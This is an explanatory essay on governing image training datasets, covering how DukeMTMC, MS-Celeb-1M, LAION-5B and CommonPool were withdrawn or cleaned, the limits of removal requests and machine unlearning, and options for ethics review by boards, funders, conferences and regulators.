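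In 72 of the 73 cases involving DukeMTMC, the researchers had used a derived dataset rather than the original. This was usually DukeMTMC-ReID, which crops the footage to single pedestrians so that developers can train software to recognise the same person on different cameras. Making DukeMTMC-ReID apparently took no new filming or manual labelling. For MS-Celeb-1M, 11 of the 54 uses involved the original, 17 a derived dataset and 26 a model already trained on its pictures. Peng and colleagues found 20 public code repositories that still offered such models.

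Derived datasets also use pictures in ways that no reviewer of the original dataset would have seen. Of 41 derived datasets and models, 21 made a new application possible. One added medical masks to LFW's faces for research on recognising people who cover their faces. Seven added labels, such as gender, race or "attractiveness". Even if Tomasi's team had kept to its protocol, the board could have judged only the motion research it described.

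The withdrawals were badly explained. Microsoft said it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over". Duke's website went offline, and the apology ran in a student newspaper that few users in other countries would have read. Neither organisation asked people to stop using the data, and both licences disappeared with the websites. People on Reddit asked where they could still get copies.

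The licences had done little to restrict use. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research and forbade redistribution, but just three of the 21 repositories with models trained on it repeated the non-commercial condition. One developer said in an online forum that people assume data licences don't apply to models "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues stress that this part of their evidence is anecdotal.

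Problems can also emerge long after a project ends. In 2019, twelve years after LFW's release, its curators added a warning against commercial use of its test results. By then, face recognition had become good enough to sell, and at least four companies were advertising their LFW scores. A review board must keep its records of a study for only three years after the research ends.

### Tiny Images and LAION-5B

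The curators of Tiny Images handled its withdrawal better. In the notice that TNW (2020) reprinted, they apologised for the offensive categories, said the dataset would not return, and asked everyone to delete existing copies. They explained that the 80 million pictures, each 32 pixels square, were too many and too small for anyone to clean reliably by hand.

Datasets derived from Tiny Images remained available after the notice, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which students have long used to learn image classification. Their creators relabelled the pictures, so the slurs did not carry over, but some pictures of people did. CIFAR-100, which is still in use, has 3,000 pictures in the categories baby, boy, girl, man and woman.

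When LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023, it asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version in two editions, one labelled "research-safe", after comparing the dataset's links with lists from child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). A replacement gives honest users a reason to delete their old copies, because they can carry on working without them.

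The cleaning was only as complete as the partners' lists in 2024. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes LAION's scientific lead, who described the dataset as free of links known to those partners. If they identify more abuse images later, LAION will have to clean the dataset again. LAION also released the dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is perpetual and irrevocable, so it can publish a better version but can't cancel anyone's permission to use the present one.

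### One request for removal

The patient who found medical records in LAION-5B asked for their removal. A LAION team member replied that the website would have to do this, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images". Hong and colleagues trace how personal information passes from a website to an archive, a link table, downloaded copies and finally a model, and a different party can act at each step.

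| Where the record is | Who can remove it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The site's operator | Copies on other sites |
| Web archive | The archive | Snapshots that others have copied, and tables built from them |
| Link table | The curator or the hosting platform | Older versions of the table |
| Downloaded pictures | Each person who has them | Copies whose holders nobody can trace |
| Trained model | The developer | Copies of the model elsewhere |

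LAION's reply was partly right. If the website deletes the picture, the link stops working in every table, and new users can't download it. But the caption stays in the table and may contain the patient's name. The website's operator may also refuse or no longer answer. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, so a patient who persuaded LAION to delete the entry might have to make the same request to CommonPool's team.

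European law is less lenient towards curators who hold only links. Andrews and colleagues note that Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to request erasure of their personal data. If an organisation has made the data public and must erase them, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others that the person wants links and copies erased. The article has exceptions, including one for research that erasure would seriously impair.

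Archives are harder to correct. Common Crawl's snapshots mostly contain the text of web pages and the addresses of pictures, so anyone who builds a new table from an old snapshot will list the record again. Pennekamp and colleagues describe another public archive, the Wayback Machine, as effectively immutable.

Removing a row is easy, but anyone with both the old and new versions of the dataset can compare them and find exactly which rows someone wanted removed. A curator can reduce this risk by deleting many other rows at the same time. LAION's dataset shrank from about 5.85 billion entries to 5.5 billion, so the 2,236 removed links to suspected abuse images are mixed in with hundreds of millions of other deleted rows.

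A request to delete a picture has almost no effect on copies that have already been downloaded. The DataComp datasets have been downloaded 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024 alone, though these figures must include many repeats and smaller subsets. Even if only 10,000 downloads had led to a stored set of pictures, and 99% of the holders deleted the picture when asked, 100 copies would remain. CommonPool's curators keep no list of holders, so they don't know where to send the request. They also can't withdraw permission to use the table, because its Creative Commons licence, which allows commercial use, is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms.

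All this assumes the patient knows about the entry. LAION's team once pointed people to a public search tool where they could look for their own pictures, but that website is offline. Such a tool also helps strangers look for medical records.

### Making a model forget

At the last step, the developer would have to change a model that has already learned from the picture. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been used. If M is the training procedure, D the training data, x the patient's record and U the unlearning procedure, the developer wants

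U(M(D), x) ≈ M(D without x).

The sign ≈ means that the procedures on both sides would produce any given model with nearly the same probability. Differential privacy provides a similar guarantee in advance. If a developer trained with a very small ε, the model hardly depends on any single record, so there is little to unlearn.

Retraining without the record meets the goal exactly, but for a large model it can cost many millions of dollars. Developers can lower the cost by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. They then need to retrain only one of these models to handle one request. But 20 requests scattered at random would affect about 13 of the parts, and 100 would affect nearly all of them. Each model also learns from less data, which usually makes it worse.

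Most research therefore looks for shortcuts. A typical method trains the model a little further to make it worse at the material it should forget while keeping it good at everything else. Tests on language models suggest that this often hides knowledge without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues compressed models trained this way by rounding their internal numbers, a routine way to save memory. With methods designed to keep the model useful, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after. The unlearning had changed the numbers so little that rounding often undid it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and then asked about others. The models recovered 88% of their original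 accuracy.

Both tests concern facts in text, so the results may not apply to a single medical photograph in an image generator. They still show why a developer can't settle the patient's request just by entering the caption and checking that the model doesn't produce a copy. Someone with the model's files could try to recover the photograph by compressing the model or training it further, and someone who also has the earlier version can compare the two.

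A more practical remedy is to delete the record from the training data and wait for the next model, which will be trained without the picture. Developers replace their models often, so the patient has to put up with the old one for some months. That is tolerable if only the developer runs it. If the developer has published the model's files, other people can keep using the old version indefinitely.

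When waiting is unacceptable, the alternative is to delete the model. Stanford's report on LAION-5B recommended that models trained on the dataset "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). In 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other users uploaded copies there again.

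The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can obtain orders requiring companies to delete data. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, had to delete the pictures of people who had closed their accounts and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. The Commission had accused it of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping pictures after users closed their accounts. The Commission's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the company to delete pictures and algorithms and to tell third parties to do the same. These cases rested on a company's conduct towards its own users or customers. A curator who scrapes strangers' pictures has usually promised them nothing, so a similar case would be harder to bring.

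### Controlled access

Genetics researchers avoid much of this trouble by not publishing sensitive data openly. The US National Institutes of Health keeps data from many studies in an archive called dbGaP. To use a dataset, a researcher describes the planned work, and an official of the researcher's institution signs the application. A data access committee then checks that the plan fits what the original participants agreed to, which may be limited to diabetes research. Approval lasts a year, after which the researcher must renew it or destroy the data. The researcher also promises not to identify anyone and must report a leak within 24 hours.

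This system gives the archive a list of everyone who holds the data, so it can forward removal requests to them. It would have suited DukeMTMC, and the board had required something similar. A committee could have asked the military academies what they wanted the footage for.

The use agreement needs to be more precise than most dataset licences. Peng and colleagues want curators to state whether their terms apply to trained models, and to require permission for derived datasets outside an approved list. If the curators know who is in the pictures, they can also offer what Andrews and colleagues call dynamic consent, which lets participants allow or refuse particular uses through a website as they come up.

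An agreement can also expire. For example, it could require users to delete each version of a dataset after a year and download the next one, which would leave out whatever people had asked the curators to remove. Within twelve months, each removal request would reach every user who follows the agreement. Users of link tables need fresh versions anyway, since more than a fifth of CommonPool's links failed within two years. However, nobody could exactly repeat an experiment on an expired version unless an archive kept a sealed copy for that purpose.

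A dataset should have a named steward for as long as people use it, to answer requests, watch for misuse and keep a permanent page where a withdrawal notice stays visible. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues checked had a permanent identifier, and in 42 papers they could not work out which dataset the researchers had used. An institution makes a better steward than a person because people change jobs. One of DukeMTMC's creators had left Duke by the time the board investigated. Curators told Peng and colleagues that their work already earns too little credit and that a duty of stewardship would discourage them further. *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, an essay from Princeton CITP, suggests giving the task to a publicly funded computing service for academics, which would at least have paid staff.

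The steward could also receive reports of problems, defined more broadly than under the Common Rule to include those the curators expected. It should have to tell registered users what to delete and by when. The researcher who noticed suspicious keywords in LAION-5B and couldn't get anyone to act could then have reported them to the steward.

Controlled access could easily shut out the people who find such problems. Thiel and the CommonPool auditors used public link tables. If access had been controlled, a steward who disliked criticism could have turned them away. Access terms copied from genetics would also have forbidden the CommonPool auditors' online searches for résumé owners. Auditors therefore need their own route to the data, with permission to attempt identification under supervision and a right to appeal to someone other than the steward. They also need that route after a dataset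 is withdrawn, because researchers can't study how a dataset shaped the systems in daily use if it has disappeared, as Crawford and Paglen point out in a passage quoted by Peng and colleagues.

Committees are slow and favour applicants from established institutions, so a student or an independent researcher may never get an official's signature. These drawbacks are acceptable for pictures such as DukeMTMC's, which nobody else could have recorded. They are harder to justify for a table of links to the open web, because a well-funded company that fails to get access can build its own table from Common Crawl's snapshots. For those tables, free registration with an expiry date would be better. It would turn few people away and provide a list of users to whom the patient's request could be sent.

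## Who reviews, and with what power

Institutional review boards can refuse permission for a study. This power comes from commitments that universities and hospitals make in return for federal money, and nobody has measured how well the boards use it. For most scraped datasets, nobody outside the project can refuse permission to start. A dataset steward can ask registered users to delete a picture, but no law requires curators to appoint a steward.

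### Five members and a written promise

Section 46.107 of the Common Rule requires a board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. They must include at least one person who is mainly a scientist, one who is not, and one who has no other connection with the institution, even through close family. One person, such as a retired teacher from the town, can meet two of these conditions. The board can't approve anything at a full meeting unless a non-scientist is present. Members may not vote on a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The board may invite outside experts to advise it, but they can't vote.

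Under these rules, a cardiologist, a nurse, a psychologist, a lawyer and a retired teacher could legally review the plan for CommonPool. None of them would need to know how often a face detector misses a child's face. They could invite a computer scientist to help, but they would first have to notice that the plan raised questions they couldn't answer.

The board's power comes from an assurance, in which an institution promises the government to follow the Common Rule in federally supported research. OHRP, the federal office that oversees the boards, administers a standard version. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the penalties for breaking the promise in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). OHRP can demand corrections, insist on reviewing some or all of the institution's projects itself, or suspend the assurance. An institution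 without an assurance can't get federal money for covered research.

OHRP used its enforcement powers against the New York State Psychiatric Institute after learning in 2021 that a participant in a study there of a treatment for depression and reduced mobility had died by suicide. According to a news story excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, investigators found problems far beyond that study, including in how the institute's board reviewed proposals. OHRP paused all HHS-funded clinical research at the institute, and the National Institutes of Health suspended all its grants for research on people there. Scientists whose own studies were sound lost their funding too, which gives managers elsewhere a strong reason to take their boards seriously.

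For a covered study, people other than the researchers decide whether the work may proceed before it starts, and they can stop it. The safeguards that curators use today lack at least one of these features. Curators fill in datasheets themselves, and outside auditors usually examine the data after thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Few inspections and no measure of success

About 1,800 organisations run some 2,300 boards in the United States. Between 2010 and 2021, OHRP completed 88 inspections, two-thirds of them in response to allegations, and in 2021 it completed none. Its officials told GAO they aim for three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, OHRP would need about 410 years to inspect each of the 1,641 organisations under its oversight once.

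OHRP's inspections are thorough. A team of eight to ten people reads the files of 30 to 50 studies and watches the board meet. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects far more often, about 133 times a year over the same period, but it looks at no more than three protocols each time and inspects only boards that review research on drugs, devices and other products it regulates. A board that reviewed only data research would be inspected by OHRP or not at all.

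Neither agency had assessed whether boards actually protect people. Nine of the 11 boards in GAO's sample collected performance data, but they mostly counted reviews, timed them, asked whether customers were satisfied or checked compliance with the rules. Only three tracked complaints, rule-breaking by investigators or unexpected risks to subjects. Even those counts are hard to interpret, because a study in which nobody gets hurt may have been safe without the board. They would be harder still to interpret for datasets, because a patient in a clinical trial usually notices an injury, while an applicant whose résumé is in CommonPool may never connect a case of identity theft with the dataset.

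GAO has also tested boards by inventing a medical device and sending a protocol for it to three independent boards, which review other organisations' research for a fee. One approved it, GAO reported in 2009. OHRP also accepted the registration of a board that GAO had made up. HHS officials said they didn't check whether such registrations were true and lacked the staff to do so. Three boards are too few to estimate how often reviewers miss a fraud, but the test shows how much a board depends on what applicants write.

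GAO made four recommendations in 2023, including that HHS examine ways to measure boards' effectiveness. GAO still lists all four as open, with two partly addressed. The FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection in 2023 and 2024. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

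### One protocol and 43 boards

Sending boards the same study is the best way to find out whether they agree. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 that they had to do this for an observational study of health care at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs sites. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it expedited review, 31 put it before a full meeting, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. The team's staff spent about 4,680 hours on the applications, or 109 hours per site.

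All the boards reviewed the same study under the same federal rule, so most of the variation must have come from the boards themselves. They disagreed much more about procedure than about the outcome, since 42 of the 43 let the study go ahead. The example is old, and since 2020 HHS has required a single board for most research that it supports at several institutions, so a team like Green's would no longer have to submit 43 applications. But if two universities scrape the same patient forum for separate projects, each can still go to its own board and get a different answer.

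Boards probably agree even less about online data, since staff at 59 boards disagreed in the survey about which social computing projects need review. Pennekamp and colleagues, who cite that survey, also describe interviews with 16 researchers who measure internet traffic and services. These researchers report learning their ethics from mentors and peers because boards lack the technical background to assess such work. Board staff in the survey also reported lacking technical expertise, so the complaint doesn't come only from researchers who may dislike review.

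### The case against boards and the reply

Critics object first to the delay. A 286-day wait is more than twice as long as the CommonPool team took to download its pictures, and it could use up most of a student's one-year grant. Also, if universities had to wait for boards and companies didn't, the companies would collect the same pages sooner and publish less about them.

Many critics also think boards protect their institutions more than the subjects. A failure can cost a whole university its funding, so its staff have good reason to demand whatever would look right to an inspector, such as a longer consent form, whether or not it helps anyone. The university also earns money from research and may not want its board to reject many studies. Independent boards have a different conflict, since the organisations they review pay them. Relias Media's *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research?*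 discusses a 2023 article by Green and Rosenfeld, who call such conflicts of interest a threat to ethical research.

Independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, while mergers, some driven by private equity, reduced the number of these boards. WCG, which approved Sony AI's image set, grew through such mergers. A company that volunteers for review can choose its reviewer and try another if it dislikes the decision. There is no sign that WCG was lenient with Sony AI, whose precautions went well beyond the federal minimum.

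Defenders of the system point to what it prevents. CARE Q's April 2025 joint statement, *The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP)*, compares OHRP's protection of research participants to the Federal Aviation Administration's protection of airline passengers. The comparison is apt in one respect, because a safety system that works produces few visible events. Counts of days and forms leave out the risky studies that researchers improved, or never proposed, because they knew a board would read the plan. But research review has no equivalent of the accident rates that can be used to judge an aviation regulator.

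The evidence on consistency and expertise is an argument against sending web-scale datasets to 2,300 separate boards as they now operate. It is a much weaker argument against reviewing datasets before release. A delay of some weeks would have inconvenienced CommonPool's users only slightly, whereas its curators could never fully recall the dataset once it was released.

### The federal office since 2025

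If boards took on datasets, OHRP would have to write the guidance, and it is much weaker than when GAO examined it. It has shrunk to about ten people. It also lost its director, Molly Klote, effective 18 July 2025, as Defino (2025) reports in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*. Klote had just arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund a new staff member to study parts of the revised rule. According to the advocacy group 27 UNIHTED's *NIH Vigils Newsletter 6/21/26*, the office had lost its main leaders and over half its employees by June 2026.

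The psychiatric institute's case suggests how much work ten people can handle. Lisa Buchanan, who then ran OHRP's compliance division, estimated that the investigation took 60% to 70% of the division's time. An unsigned article on Puresource News reports that the institute agreed in December 2024 to continue its reforms, with at least one site visit within a year, and that the visit has not taken place. It also quotes an HHS press secretary as saying that OHRP "remains fully engaged and capable".

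Even a fully staffed OHRP relies heavily on the institutions it oversees. If it decides to pursue a substantial complaint, it asks the institution to investigate itself and report back, according to the HHS website. This works tolerably for a hospital with patients who complain, but it would work poorly for a scraped dataset because the people in it rarely know there is anything to complain about.

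The advisory committee SACHRP can't fill the gap either, because HHS abolished it in March 2025. HHS had set it up in 2003 as a panel of volunteer experts, and its guidance on AI was among its last substantial products (Bourque and Hesse, *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research*, 2025). In response to GAO's criticism, OHRP had also asked the committee how to measure boards' effectiveness, and the committee approved its answer in October 2023.

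### Reviews that need no human subject

Several other bodies review AI research whether or not it involves human subjects. They differ mainly in who starts the review, when it happens and what the reviewers can stop.

| Review | Who triggers it | When | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board | An investigator with a covered study | Before the study starts | The study at that institution |
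| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | An applicant to a participating grant programme | After the programme picks the proposal, before it pays | The grant |
| Ethics review at NeurIPS | A reviewer who flags a submitted paper | After the data exist, often after their release | The paper's place at the conference |
| Company review | The company's own policy or managers | Whenever the company chooses | Whatever management allows |

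Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 with an AI grant programme at the university. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed it, described its first year in 2021. Researchers attach a short statement to their grant application, describing the project's risks to society and to groups within it and what they will do about them. The grant programme judges scientific merit as usual, then passes the proposals it wants to fund to a panel of faculty members from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. The panel can accept the statement, offer advice, or ask the researchers to think again and reply. The programme releases the money only after the researchers complete this process.

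The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the researchers to respond further on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and all 41 eventually passed. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, misuse of the results and poor representation in datasets. A board under the Common Rule has little reason to raise most of these. For the job seekers' portraits, the panel could have asked what would happen to rejected applicants and required an answer before the team received any money.

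All 26 researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the panel's review again, and 15 (58%) said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. The respondents also had reason to answer favorably, since the panel had turned nobody down and the people surveying them had designed the review. The survey is good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a panel and modest evidence that it changes projects, but it can't show whether the panel would refuse a harmful project whose leader wouldn't change it.

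Stanford has since extended the review to other internal grant programmes, including Stanford Impact Labs, a social science programme. Waeiss and colleagues preferred the Stanford model to expanding review boards, but three of them had helped to build it. They may well be right, but independent evaluations would carry more weight.

The panel only has power over the grant, so a researcher with other money can ignore it. But any funder could copy the method without waiting for HHS to change the Common Rule. The National Science Foundation paid for part of CommonPool. If it had required such a review as a condition of the grant, the curators would have had to discuss the risks with outsiders before spending the money, whether or not the pictures were private or the people in them identifiable.

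### Review after the data exist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced ethics review in 2020. Technical reviewers can flag an ethical concern in a paper, and separately recruited ethics reviewers then comment on it. The programme chairs decide whether to accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. Since 2021 authors have also had to state on a checklist, among other things, whether they discussed how they obtained consent from people in their data, and whether the data contain personal information or offensive content. An honest "no" doesn't by itself lead to rejection.

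This review covers both companies and universities if they want to publish, but the data may already be public by then. LAION released LAION-5B in March 2022, before the conference reviewed the paper about it. That autumn, the paper won one of the conference's awards for outstanding work on datasets. Stanford's report on the abuse images came out a year later. CommonPool's table was online in April 2023, months before NeurIPS accepted Gadre and colleagues' paper. If the chairs had rejected either paper, the links would still have been online.

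The conference could gain more influence by asking curators to keep a dataset private until it has decided on the paper, and to have a child-safety organisation screen the links in the meantime. Many would agree because they badly want the publication. In its code of ethics, the conference already asks authors to avoid withdrawn datasets such as DukeMTMC. None of this affects a developer that publishes nothing about its training data.

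### Review inside companies

Unlike any outside body, a company's own reviewers can open the secret training data, question the engineers and, if managers back them, halt a crawl the same day. How much they achieve overall depends on those managers.

Facebook's experiment on moods shows how easily a study can escape outside review. In January 2012 the company ran a week-long experiment on 689,003 users, showing some fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, to see whether their own posts changed. A researcher at Cornell University helped design the study and write it up. Cornell's review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment and held the data. After an outcry in 2014, the journal that had published the study noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Facebook then set up an internal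 review process, which is not accountable to anyone outside the company.

Outside advisers have little power if a company can ignore their advice. Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts, and in 2022 a majority of them opposed a trial of drones carrying Tasers. The company's chief executive announced plans for such drones in schools anyway. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations worked because they embarrassed the company, but members who resign can't review its later projects.

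According to recommendations published on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, many company laboratories have more resources than university committees and have experimented with considering effects on society. But critics say the laboratories are opaque about their decisions, and that many make important choices about research without involving anyone from outside. The lack of outsiders is a more serious problem for a training dataset, because the company's staff are unlikely to include someone from each of the patient forums and local websites that its crawler visits.

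Companies sometimes avoid independent review when it would clearly have been useful. A London hospital trust gave Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients for work on a kidney-injury app. The patients had not explicitly consented, and no research ethics committee had approved the project. The World Health Organization's report *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) uses the case to argue that such research needs oversight. The trust and DeepMind maintained that consent was implied, a claim that a committee could have tested before the trust shared the records.

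### The World Health Organization's recommendations

The report, which WHO announced on 21 September 2026, is the most detailed international attempt so far to adapt ethics review to AI. It covers only health research, defined broadly enough to include analysis of large collections of social media posts. Its experts agree with SACHRP that many studies exempted because their data are public or anonymous still raise ethical concerns. They add that committees tend to review research before anyone understands its risks, and that private companies may not submit theirs at all.

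WHO sees the pace of AI development as a further difficulty, since a drug can take a decade to get from the laboratory to patients, while an AI product may reach the market within 12 months of the research behind it. WHO also suggests that the definition of research may have to expand to cover building a commercial tool or adapting a large model for local use. This would matter for datasets because a company can currently avoid the American definition of research by keeping its results to itself.

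WHO wants funders, journals, data access committees and regulators to share the work of review, because the volume of fast AI research could overwhelm committees. It also describes, but does not insist on, a system modelled on the EU's AI Act. Committees would examine projects that pose a high or unacceptable risk, while lower-risk projects might get a quicker review. Researchers could be asked for an independently produced risk assessment that explains the classification. Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for AI in health care, with oversight that depends on a project's stage of development and its possible effect on people. For a scraped dataset, this could mean a short review of the crawl and a much stricter one before release.

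The division of labour is sensible, but when a funder, a journal and a committee share responsibility, each can assume that another has done the review. CommonPool involved a funder, many universities and a conference, yet its datasheet recorded no formal ethics review. WHO describes its recommendations as considerations and a starting point, so they would bind no one until a government or an institution adopted them.

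### Affected communities and precedent

In the abstract of *A Review-Based Regulatory Framework for AI*, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026), Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas argue that the Belmont Report's three principles don't fit AI as long as they apply only to human subjects. They introduce the concept of an "object of research" to extend protection to the communities an AI system affects, including its direct users, third parties it acts on, and populations affected when many organisations deploy it.

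The applicant whom a hiring model rejects would clearly count as a third party, so reviewers would have to consider a person the Common Rule does not cover. The wedding guest is a harder case. Someone whose picture helped train a model may never use it or have it make a decision about them. A review system for datasets would also have to name the people in the data, the data subjects, or it would protect only model subjects.

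The paper's other main idea is to change how AI systems are classified by risk. The EU's AI Act sorts them into levels using written categories. Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas would keep the levels but let expert boards decide where each system belongs, with earlier decisions guiding later ones, so that the categories would grow as new uses appeared. For example, a board might put a dataset of faces from a closed patient forum in the high-risk class. If another team then proposed to scrape a forum for people with debts, the board could reason from the earlier decision, even though legislators had anticipated neither case.

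Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas base this on the history of medical research, in which expert reviewers coped with unforeseen technologies such as gene editing. That history only partly supports them. American boards seldom publish their decisions and don't have to follow one another's, which helps explain why 43 of them treated one protocol in four different ways. A system of precedent would need published reasons, a way to appeal and probably far fewer boards. It would also give the first cases great influence, so later boards could repeat a careless early approval.

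### Companies without federal research money

An American company that scrapes the web with its own money has not given the government an assurance, so OHRP has no assurance to suspend. A sponsor or journal may still insist on review, as *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* notes, but a company can operate without either.

A state can close part of this gap by statute. Since 2002, Maryland has required all research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it. The law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued in 2014 that Facebook's experiment on moods had broken this law. But the law also uses the federal definitions, so a company in Maryland that scrapes open web pages could still argue, as a university could, that it has no human subjects.

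The FDA's method is more promising because it ties review to permission to sell. A drug company that has never taken a federal grant still sends its trials to a review board, because the FDA expects properly reviewed trials when it decides whether to approve a drug. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) considers what AI regulators could learn from this kind of premarket scrutiny. Applied to training data, the FDA's method would bar a developer from selling a model until an independent reviewer had approved the data behind it. The proposal by Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas could work similarly, because the AI Act applies to companies that want to sell in the EU regardless of who funds them.

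Controlling sales wouldn't directly affect a nonprofit such as LAION, which gave its dataset away, but it could do so indirectly. If commercial developers could train only on reviewed data, curators who wanted companies to use their datasets would have to submit them for review, much as a supplier of drug ingredients has to satisfy its customers' regulator. Sales controls wouldn't cover a company that trained a model only for its own use, even if it used the model to screen job applicants. To do that, the law would have to regulate the use of models as well as their sale.
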